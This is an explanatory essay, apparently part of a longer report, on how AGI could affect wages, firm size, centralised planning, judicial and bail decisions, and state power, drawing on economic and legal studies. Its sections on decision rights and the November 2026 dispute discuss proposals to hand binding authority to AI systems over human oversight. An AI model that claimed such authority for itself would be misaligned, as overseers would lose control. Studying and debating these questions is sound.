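Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that workers as a group earn more after AGI than before it. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, commend him for defining it in economic terms. The definition separates knowing how to do the work from having enough computing power to apply that knowledge everywhere.

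Under this definition, people are still worth paying because they save compute. If replacing an accountant for a day takes compute that could otherwise produce $200 worth of goods, the accountant can earn up to $200 for the day. But wages stop growing with the economy. Compute keeps expanding while the number of people doesn't, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

Restrepo argues that total wages rise. Some workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce there what they produced before. An efficient economy would let them do so if their work were worth more there, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much.

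But the comparison is with an economy that uses no compute. Wages in the table above also never fall below their starting value of 1, though they fall far below their peak. The two papers therefore mostly agree, and neither shows that people will earn as much as they do now. The argument also assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, but a zone without AGI would need land and would have to outbid data centres for it.

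Restrepo also divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks, and he expects machines to take over all such work eventually. Hospitality, crafts and judging may be supplementary. People might keep doing these jobs indefinitely because, in Fortune's (2026) summary, the work isn't important enough to bother automating. A judge could therefore keep the job after AGI without being better at it than a machine, but could not expect the salary to grow as fast as the economy.

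### How much AGI the argument needs

The fourth premise requires more than most definitions of AGI do. METR's definition covers only non-physical work, and the one in OpenAI's Charter covers only "most" economically valuable work. A system could meet either definition and still leave roofing, nursing and much other work to people. For this argument, such a system counts as partial automation, however intelligent it is.

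The argument also doesn't require a single general system. Restrepo assigns each kind of work its own compute requirement, and a separate program could do each kind. A complete set of domain systems, with robots for the physical tasks, would affect wages the same way a general system would.

Generality matters more for how long new jobs last. Korinek and Suh point out that new jobs mostly recombine old mental tasks. Writing prompts for AI, for example, involves deciding what you want, reading the result and trying again. A general system that can do all the old tasks could take over a new job almost as soon as someone invents it.

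One domain-specific system may be enough to displace a profession if it can do all of the profession's paid tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, so software that helps with it can make the rest more valuable. Jones contrasts them with Uber drivers, whose wages fall if AI automates everything they do. A self-driving system can take over a driver's last paid task without having general intelligence. Restrepo's model implies a similar sudden loss for people whose skills apply only to automated tasks, since they have no other work to move to. They may be able to retrain if AGI hasn't arrived, but retraining would be of little help to a 60-year-old driver.

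### Weak links and slow growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". If the tasks that become free account for a share s of the economy, they calculate that output grows by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

When s is 90% and σ is 0.5, this gives the tenfold increase in the example. But software makes up only about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited free cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output then rises by 18% with their preferred σ of 0.3, and by 50% with a σ of 0.5. These figures exclude anything the displaced office workers would produce in other jobs, so the gains would be larger if they found work.

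Their evidence for a low σ includes the history of computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computers could easily substitute for other inputs, businesses would probably have spent a growing share on them as they got cheaper.

The 18% also leaves out AI's effect on research, which could produce better machines and further automation. Jones and Tonetti include this feedback in two simulations. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its existing trend. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines will eventually do every task or people will always keep a few. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before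 2060 unless some essential tasks stay human. (An infinite income isn't a serious forecast, but it does show that nothing in the model limits growth once the last human task is gone.)

Jones and Tonetti based the simulations on an unusual measure, ChatGPT's estimates of how much of each task machines had taken over in each decade. When they halve the resulting rate of automation, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Errors in ChatGPT's estimates would change the simulated dates but not the general point about weak links.

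### Robots, human service and scarce resources

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that people will soon stop being the weak links in economic growth. Jones and Tonetti think people will still be needed for several decades to rewire old buildings, run kindergartens and help confused dementia patients through the night. The blog's author expects that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever such tasks growth requires, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040.

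Nearly all of this disagreement is about when robots will be able to do general physical work. Office tests and puzzle games provide little evidence either way, because a model can do well on them without doing any physical work. The blog's author thinks that the remaining obstacles are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. If so, people could soon lose physical jobs to robots too. If hardware takes decades, electricians could still earn high wages after AI can do all cognitive work, at least until enough displaced office workers have retrained.

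Demand for human service may last longer, since it doesn't depend on what machines can do. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. Restrepo doubts that people will insist on a human if the alternative is good enough. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and asks who would still go to a human one. Some people would, but probably fewer if the human charged $200 an hour, so a preference for people protects wages only as long as customers or governments are willing to pay for it.

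Scarce compute also protects workers, because it makes them expensive to replace. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. Even at the lower figure for the brain, matching a billion workers would take 10²⁵ operations a second, 10,000 times what those computers could perform. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, and the brain is a poor guide to how much compute some tasks need, since a computer can add two numbers in a single operation. Still, people could know how to automate every job well before they have enough hardware to do it.

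A shortage of computer chips could be good for workers, but a shortage of land, minerals or energy could lower their wages by limiting how many machines an economy can build to complement them. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that accounts for 10% of production, wages peak after about ten years even in the scenario with slow automation. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) adds organisational and political change to the list of possible limits, which would include a government taking six years to approve a power station.

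### Why firms exist

These models treat an economy as a collection of tasks and leave out who organises them. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy each task from one another. He answered that using a market is costly, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree on a price, write a contract and check the work. Firms do a job themselves when that is cheaper than buying it.

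Cheaper contracting alone makes firms smaller, but AI can also lower the cost of doing work inside the firm. For example, a fund administration firm can check a set of prices itself for $100. An outside specialist charges $85, but finding, negotiating with and supervising the specialist adds $25, so the firm does the work itself. If an AI agent cuts that $25 to $5, the total falls to $90 and the firm buys the service. But if AI also cuts the in-house cost to $80, the firm keeps doing the work itself.

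Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents that act for buyers and sellers to make searching, communicating and contracting much cheaper. In slides on the same work, Horton and colleagues explain that many transaction costs are labour costs, since somebody has to read the brochures and make the calls. They cite Kurt Vonnegut's essay on buying envelopes as a counterexample, because some people enjoy running errands.

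Agents could also create new costs. Shahidi and colleagues mention congestion and prices that are harder to compare, and leave the overall effect on welfare open. If asking for a quote costs nothing, a supplier that used to get 20 requests a week could get 20,000, most from agents with no serious intention of buying. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a customer who is pleased with an agent's purchase but can't tell whether it found the best offer or favoured a sponsored one. Checking the agent's choices then becomes another transaction cost.

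A domain system for contracting wouldn't need to be AGI to compare quotes for standard services and negotiate the price. A ten-year outsourcing deal is harder, because the parties have to consider changes in law, technology and their own plans. AGI might write a better contract, but it couldn't foresee everything. A firm can handle surprises more easily because a manager can give employees different work, so firms would still have some reason to exist.

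### What headquarters knows

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can't gather the knowledge they need to run an economy, because it is scattered among the people who use it. Much of it is also tacit, meaning people can't easily write it down. A shop manager may know which customers will accept a substitute when the usual bread runs out, without being able to explain how. This is a reason to let the manager place the orders and, within a firm, for headquarters to delegate.

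Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI could weaken this reason. It could turn tacit local knowledge into something that headquarters can own and use, for example by learning from thousands of a manager's past orders. It could also process far more information than a human head office can. In slides on the same work, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson start from the principle that decisions belong where the knowledge is, so if the knowledge moves to headquarters, decisions can move there too.

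They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early evidence "largely consistent" with this. The evidence can't show that advanced AI is responsible, because older technology could produce the same pattern. Brynjolfsson and Benzell had already argued in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2018) that ordinary information technology makes it easier to centralise decisions.

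AI adds to the older technology because, as *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) emphasises, it can acquire tacit knowledge the way people do, and firms can then use that knowledge on a scale that no one person's time allows. A good shop manager can run one or perhaps two shops, but a program that has learned to order bread equally well can do it for a thousand shops at once. The program needs to model only shops, customers and deliveries, so a domain-specific planning system would be enough.

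The knowledge may not last, however. A manager notices that a bakery is opening across the road partly because the job requires it. If software places all the orders, the manager has less reason to pay attention, and headquarters may be left with detailed but outdated information about customers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge the related problem that centralisation can weaken people's incentives to develop their skills. They also discuss conditions that could still favour local decisions, and warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation.

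Unlike planning deliveries to shops, planning a whole economy would mean covering nearly every industry, which would require AGI or a very large collection of domain systems. Even that might not be enough, because firms and households would have AI too and could change their own plans faster than before. Hayek's argument is therefore much weaker when applied to a supermarket's head office than to a national planning ministry.

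AI's overall effect on the size of firms is uncertain, because cheaper contracts favour smaller firms while better central planning favours larger ones. Both changes can happen in the same company. Ride-hailing companies, for example, already set fares with central software, while most of their drivers are contractors.

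## From better decisions to the right to decide

A ride-hailing company can let software set its fares because the fares were the company's to set. A judge can't hand over bail so easily. The judge has a decision right, meaning recognised authority to make a binding decision together with a duty to answer for it, and that right comes from law. The usual argument for giving such rights to machines is short:

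1. In some domain, a system makes better decisions than the officials who make them now.
2. The people affected are owed the better decision.
3. So the system should hold the decision right.

AGI doesn't appear in the argument. A program that only made bail decisions would satisfy the first premise if it made them well enough. The conclusion also doesn't strictly follow, because a defendant who is owed a better decision could get it from a judge who takes the program's advice.

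### Prediction and judgement

In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb separate two parts of a decision. Prediction uses the information you have to produce information you don't have. Judgement is working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

Suppose a program correctly predicts that a defendant has a 50% chance of missing court. One judge thinks that jailing someone who would have turned up is four times as bad as a missed hearing, so she should jail only people whose risk is above 80%. Another thinks the missed hearing is four times as bad, so he should jail anyone whose risk is above 20%. Both accept the forecast, but the first judge would release this defendant and the second would jail them.

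Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in a later book, *Power and Prediction* (2022), that machine prediction lets organisations separate prediction from judgement, so that judgement can move to different people. In a court that followed a program automatically, whoever picked the cutoff would be exercising judgement in advance for thousands of cases. That might be a legislature, a committee or an employee of the software company.

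### Bail

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known evidence for the first premise. It studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Bail is a good test because the law requires judges to base the decision on a prediction, mainly of whether the defendant will return to court. The study trained an algorithm on the records of released defendants and estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to jail.

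Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If judges jail people partly because of things missing from the records, such as a threat made in the courtroom, then jailed and released defendants with identical records may pose different risks.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach them more or less at random. In an invented example, two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants.

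| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 112 |
| Algorithm, jailing the riskiest 100 of the lenient judge's 900 | 800 | 90 |

The algorithm releases as many people as the strict judge, and 22 fewer of them miss court. These outcomes are known because everyone the algorithm had to rank was in fact released. The method can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the most lenient judge jailed, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions for them.

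In the main simulation, the algorithm cut crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without raising crime. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, according to the review of the field in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it applied their habits more consistently.

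This result is impressive, but it comes from a simulation of an algorithm deciding alone. Courts that adopted risk scores gave them to judges as advice, as Virginia did for some felony sentences in the early 2000s. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared nonviolent offenders just on either side of the score at which the state recommended an alternative to prison. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the judges were paying attention to the scores. Yet overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders didn't change, there was no robust fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

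Part of the reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider the young less to blame. Full compliance with the scores would have raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual rise was 4 points. In the 2024 published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall and longer sentences for the young.

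If the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime, the judges were probably making worse decisions than the algorithm. But some of their apparent errors were judgements about what the defendant deserved, if a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same act. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research overestimated judges' prediction mistakes for this reason. They expect the same reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions, where judges aren't supposed to consider blame.

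### Two courts, two answers

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives the first premise even less support. In about half of 1,891 bail hearings, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from age and eight or so facts about criminal history, along with a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it only from about 70% to 75% and didn't make the judge's decisions any more accurate. Automatically following either the recommendation or a language model would have led to worse decisions than the judge deciding alone.

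Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got nearly the opposite result in a large mid-Atlantic city. When judges there overrode the algorithm, 90% did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. Overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. But the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of facts it didn't have, such as a defendant's mental health or drug problems, while the weaker judges were swayed by things like an out-of-state address.

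Some of the disagreement between the two studies may come from a judgement about how harsh to be rather than from the quality of the predictions. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail in 36.5% of the cases where the judge didn't see its recommendation, while the judge imposed cash bail in only 25.2% of them. A formula that is too harsh will make many mistakes even if it ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, which removes the effect of the cutoff. The tools and the judges also differed between the studies, so a court can't assume that another court's results apply to it.

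None of these tools is as good at bail decisions as Stockfish is at chess. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Roughly, given one defendant who will misbehave and one who won't, the tools give the first a higher risk score about two times in three. Most are simple statistical formulas, so a better model might do better, though perhaps not by much, because behaviour months from now depends on events that haven't happened yet. Stevenson and Doleac's own model, built under favourable conditions, explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Even a far more intelligent system might not do much better with the same records.

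Advice can also affect judges without informing them. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases, apparently because a judge who follows one is less exposed to blame if the defendant later commits a crime. That may be good for the defendants, but it has little to do with who predicts better.

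### Language models on the bench

Bail decisions can be checked against outcomes, but most of what judges do can only be tested by whether the ruling was right in law. Language models do very well on that test. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to professional judges and law students. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected both the model and the students, while sympathy didn't. The judges, however, had been swayed by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried rewording the prompts to make the model act more like a judge, without success.

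Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 in a second experiment. The model reached the legally correct outcome in 100% of cases, whereas human judges had done so in 52%. This time neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

The professional judges were legally correct only 52% of the time, but whether GPT-5 was the better judge depends on an old dispute about how judges should decide cases. Formalists think a judge should apply the law as it stands. *Judge AI* (Posner, 2026) describes these judges as closer to realists, who depart from the law when it leads to a result they consider wrong. If they are right to do that, a score for legal correctness counts some of their best decisions as errors; otherwise, GPT-5 is superhuman compared with them on that task.

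Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, uses this to challenge textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of a statute. He imagines a new republic in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a state-run model, Judge.AI, applies them. Citizens can also use it to check in advance whether something they plan to do is legal. If the model interprets texts better than the median federal judge, Kieffaber thinks textualists must welcome it, and that those who refuse were never really textualists. This seems right about anyone whose only reason for preferring human judges is that they interpret texts better. But a textualist could still argue from the text of a constitution that it gives the power to judge to people.

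Posner and Saran draw the opposite lesson from their own results, writing in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them. Practice is closer to their view. A 2026 survey of American federal judges, reported in Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, found that judges' chambers were using AI, but that most judges did not yet routinely use it to make decisions.

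### What makes you boss?

Suppose the first premise is true anyway, and the system does decide better by everyone's standard. The philosopher David Estlund, writing about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, objects to the next step, which infers authority from knowledge. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, he accepts for the sake of argument that some political decisions are better than others, that some people are wiser about them, and that the wise would act in good faith. He still denies that they should rule. His reply in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy.

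Estlund argues that the missing step is a justification that all reasonable people could accept. They needn't accept that a particular person or group is wise, because even real experts may have biases that nobody has noticed. He imagines an educated class whose members happen to be more racist than everyone else, which could cancel out the benefit of their education. A bail algorithm trained on decades of police records could have the same problem.

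There are at least three replies. Thomas Mulligan argues that the objection proves too much, since reasonable people can also object to democracy and every other form of government. Estlund needs to explain which objections count, and he deliberately leaves that mostly open in his paper on epistocracy.

The philosopher Jason Brennan, quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, denies committing the fallacy. He argues that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling over others, not that knowing best entitles anyone to rule. This reply is more troubling for courts, since a defendant in the mid-Atlantic city could reasonably complain about going to jail because of an override no better than a random one. But that complaint is against the particular judge, and it supports retraining the judge, or limiting overrides to the 10% of judges who are good at them, at least as well as it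 supports giving the decision to a machine.

The third reply is that results sometimes justify authority, at least in part. If one bail procedure wrongly jailed 10,000 people a year and another wrongly jailed 5,000, that difference seems relevant to which one the state may use. Estlund can agree, since he objects to treating knowledge as enough by itself. A legislature could adopt the better procedure, which would then have authority because the legislature had adopted it. So the second premise gives lawmakers a strong reason to act, but it doesn't give the system a decision right before they do.

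Results also depend on which options each decision-maker has. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of his argument, points out that a mediocre choice from a good set of options can beat the best choice from a poor set. The skilled judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues were more likely to order counselling or addiction treatment. A program that could only choose between jail and release might do worse than those judges even if it always made the better of its two choices.

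### Understanding and persuasion

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* extends Estlund's worry from wise people to software. It defines an algocracy as a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do within it. Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space. The system is efficient, and the workers know roughly why it works, but none of them could find anything without the software.

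Danaher thinks citizens are owed more than a rough idea of how such software works. Someone it picks for a tax audit, for example, should be able to examine and dispute the factors it used, not just be told that it finds likely evaders. But he doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of these systems, because they catch real tax evaders and may be less biased than officials. He thinks something is lost whether governments keep them or drop them, and he is fairly pessimistic about avoiding that.

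The second premise is weaker for some systems than for others. The formula behind the Public Safety Assessment uses a handful of known factors, and a defence lawyer can check the arithmetic, which nobody can do with a judge's intuition. A large language model is much harder to inspect than the formula, but it can produce written reasons, prompt a defendant to comment on them and generate a reply. Those reasons may not be the ones that produced the ruling, though people raise the same doubt about judges.

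In *Chief Justice Robots*, Eugene Volokh (2019) says we should look at what a judge produces and ignore how. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts grades them for persuasiveness without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human, because that is who it would replace. For a supreme court, it would be compared with the sort of people who get appointed to one. To write an opinion, the program drafts the best argument for each side, then picks the more persuasive one.

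Volokh expects courts to give programs the right to decide cases gradually. A program would start as a court interpreter, move on to writing briefs, and then draft opinions for a judge to sign. If judges kept signing the drafts, there would eventually be little point in asking for their approval.

Using persuasion as the test is clever because it avoids having to define a correct ruling, but it is also the proposal's weakest point. A program good enough to win for either side may be good at finding whatever moves the panel, including things that shouldn't. Volokh worries more about hackers and litigants who discover glitches, and he wants a different test for questions of fact, where a persuasive account can be false. He doesn't really disagree with Estlund about authority. He says AI judges would probably require changes to the federal and state constitutions, so the program would get its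 authority from the voters and legislators who made those changes.

Arbitration avoids much of this problem because the parties agree in advance to accept the arbitrator's ruling. Estlund objects that most people never consented to political authority, but two companies that choose an AI arbitrator have consented to its authority. Volokh suggested testing AI judges in arbitration, and in November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator that can decide construction disputes argued entirely in writing if both sides opt in. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the award, so for now the system only recommends. Consent would be a weaker justification if a builder's standard contract imposed the arbitrator on homeowners who never read the contract.

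### Keeping a person in the loop

The arbitration association's arrangement is the usual compromise, in which a person decides with advice from the machine. In theory, this gives the public both the machine's accuracy and a person to hold responsible.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better. It tended to hurt when the AI was better, because people overruled the AI in the wrong cases. The losses were concentrated in decisions, and the combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something. The experiments predate current models, so the averages are out of date. The pattern is still worrying, because as AI improves,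 more decisions will be of the kind where adding a person tended to make the result worse.

More recent trials in medicine have had mixed results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 doctors written cases that called for decisions about treatment. Those who had GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who had only the usual reference tools. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so there was no clear sign that the doctors improved on the model's answers.

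Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss when the person was a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, language models given full descriptions of medical situations identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Members of the public who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who didn't use them. The users often left out important details or missed the right answer when it came up. This is more a problem of communication than of oversight, and it would also affect a system that decided alone if it had to get its facts from the same people.

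Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, whose final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026, shows a better way to divide the work. The trial split more than 100,000 women into two groups. In one, AI scored the scans for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the other, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, where 1.55 women per thousand later developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so the results don't show whether the remaining readings by radiologists were necessary.

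Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks many rules that require a human in the loop do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required of them. Green also argued that the policies create a false sense of control, which lets governments use algorithms they couldn't otherwise defend and leaves front-line officials to take the blame. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public gets a say on whether to adopt it.

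Part of the criticism doesn't fit the courts very well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges defer too much to risk scores, and in Virginia judges deferred less over time. But this is a weak defence of oversight, because most judges' overrides were bad in the one city where researchers measured them. The better reply is that a responsible person is worth having even if they don't improve accuracy. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that public agencies are legitimate partly because someone who answers to elected officials can be punished for what goes wrong. Software can't be meaningfully punished. They want clear lines of human responsibility and require that a system's users be able to verify that it works, which is close to what Green asks for.

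That responsible person needn't be the one who handles each case. An official who chose the bail algorithm, set its cutoff and had to defend its error rate in public every year might be easier to hold to account than 60 judges each overriding it for private reasons. Case-by-case review is only one kind of human control, and on the evidence so far it often works poorly. A defendant would still need a way to appeal to someone with enough time and information to decide better than chance.

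### A system that decides alone

In January 2026 Utah announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use AI to renew prescriptions for many common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system would renew prescriptions by itself. The programme excluded drugs with a high risk of abuse, such as opioids.

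This is a real but very small decision right. A doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, so the system only has to decide whether anything has changed, and it can pass doubtful cases to a human. The evidence of accuracy was modest. Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but those cases didn't test prescription renewal, and a plan that matches a doctor's can still be wrong. Utah still allowed the system to operate, under a scheme that lets the state relax its rules for supervised trials of AI. The system's authority therefore came from a regulator that could withdraw it, and patients who didn't want to use the system could still see a doctor, a choice that bail defendants don't have.

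### The dispute of November 2026

*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. The report also drew on earlier comments by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, both made statements in favour of keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

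Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to give up their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story.

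The distinction is sensible, as the driving example shows. A self-driving car may make thousands of life-and-death decisions on a trip, but the passenger chose the destination and a legislature wrote the traffic laws. The car needs to be very good at driving, but nobody has to accept it as an authority on where to go.

Deciding bail is a bounded task that takes a few minutes, but it is also a use of state power that can put someone in jail. A bail program could be as narrow as a chess engine and still govern the defendant. The distinction between performing a task and governing is therefore different from the one between domain systems and AGI. It depends more on whether the system carries out aims that the people affected, or their representatives, have set and can change.

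Generality could strengthen the first premise of the case for authority. A bail formula can't detect that a defendant is drunk, ashamed or looking after a sick parent. A general system might recognize these things and understand what they mean, which would remove one advantage of the best human judges. It could also consider objections and explain its decisions, which would partly meet Danaher's demand for understanding.

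Greater generality doesn't answer Estlund's objection, which already assumes rulers who know best. If they knew best about more things, that would only widen the range of decisions they would rule on. Generality may even weaken the case for giving a system authority, because trust is easier to justify in a narrow domain with a visible record. According to *Authority and Expertise*, obeying an expert makes sense only if it's easier to identify the right expert and follow their instructions than to work out the answer yourself, and in politics people usually can't agree on who the experts are. They might well agree about a program that has renewed a million prescriptions, since anyone can count its mistakes. There is no comparable count for a system that decides how to divide spending between hospitals and prisons.

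## Governments and political power

A government could give machines authority over bail, tax audits and prescriptions one decision at a time, with a good reason in each case. The combined effect on the government itself is a separate question. Some people expect AI to make states too powerful for citizens to restrain, while others expect it to leave states too weak to govern.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A country can leave the corridor by ending up with either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that suppresses its citizens, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that can't protect their rights. State and society both keep trying to gain power, so staying in the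 corridor takes constant adjustment. For example, factory work made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress, and democracies responded with social security and formal collective bargaining.

### Officials, agencies and voters

Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to affect this balance through officials' discretion, the structure of agencies and democratic feedback.

Discretion is an official's freedom to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do this at empty junctions, and police officers usually use their discretion to let it go. But the regulator could see every rolling stop the software made, and it enforced the rule. If cameras and AI made human drivers equally easy to monitor, they could lose that leniency. This might at least push legislators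 to repeal rules that were tolerable only because nobody applied them strictly.

An agency's structure determines who has this discretion. In a traditional welfare office, a caseworker meets the applicant and decides. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, software settles routine cases and few caseworkers remain, so power moves to whoever designs and controls the software. AGI could extend this to complicated cases. Bullock and colleagues think centralised control may be the most important danger, because a few people could redirect a whole agency without persuading its staff.

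An AI that had learned a citizen's views could act as a "digital twin" and vote on hundreds of questions the citizen has no time to study. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin that gets its owner's interests right 99% of the time would be a reasonable proxy, but that depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a million twins vote on a proposal that 504,000 of their owners support. About 10,000 twins will vote wrongly. If the errors are spread evenly across both sides, the proposal still passes with about 503,900 votes. If every error turns a yes into a no, it fails with 494,000. Twins built on the same company's model could easily share such a bias.

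### How general the AI has to be

Bullock and colleagues use two definitions of AGI. In their introduction, they define it as AI that meets or exceeds people on "all decision making tasks". Later they say they are interested in "Expert AGI", the 90th-percentile level on Google DeepMind's scale, which they take to cover a wide range of cognitive tasks. The second definition is much weaker, because an Expert system could be worse than a tenth of skilled officials at everything it does, and useless at tasks outside its range.

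They argue that AGI may by definition beat human decision-makers on scale, cost and quality, so good governance would "essentially demand" giving most government tasks to artificial bureaucrats. This is their boldest conclusion, and it requires the stronger definition of AGI, though even that definition doesn't cover cost. With Expert AGI, an agency would still have good reasons to keep its best officials, and to keep people on the tasks that the system does badly. The idea of one vast system doing all of an agency's work also requires the stronger definition, because the system would have to be able to do every task.

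Most of Bullock and colleagues' other conclusions require much less than AGI. The US tax authority already uses narrow, rule-based software to start audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for it to handle. These audits have fallen disproportionately on Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues think a more general system could do better, since it could consider context and handle the complicated returns of the rich. Scholars were describing system-level bureaucracies by 2002, and Bullock and colleagues say that current AI already leads to centralised control and an excessive focus on what is easy to count.

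### The argument from dependence

A more specific argument explains why AI might shift the balance against citizens:

1. Rulers need many people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. This gives people leverage, because they can withhold what rulers need.
3. AI can replace people in the roles that rulers depend on.
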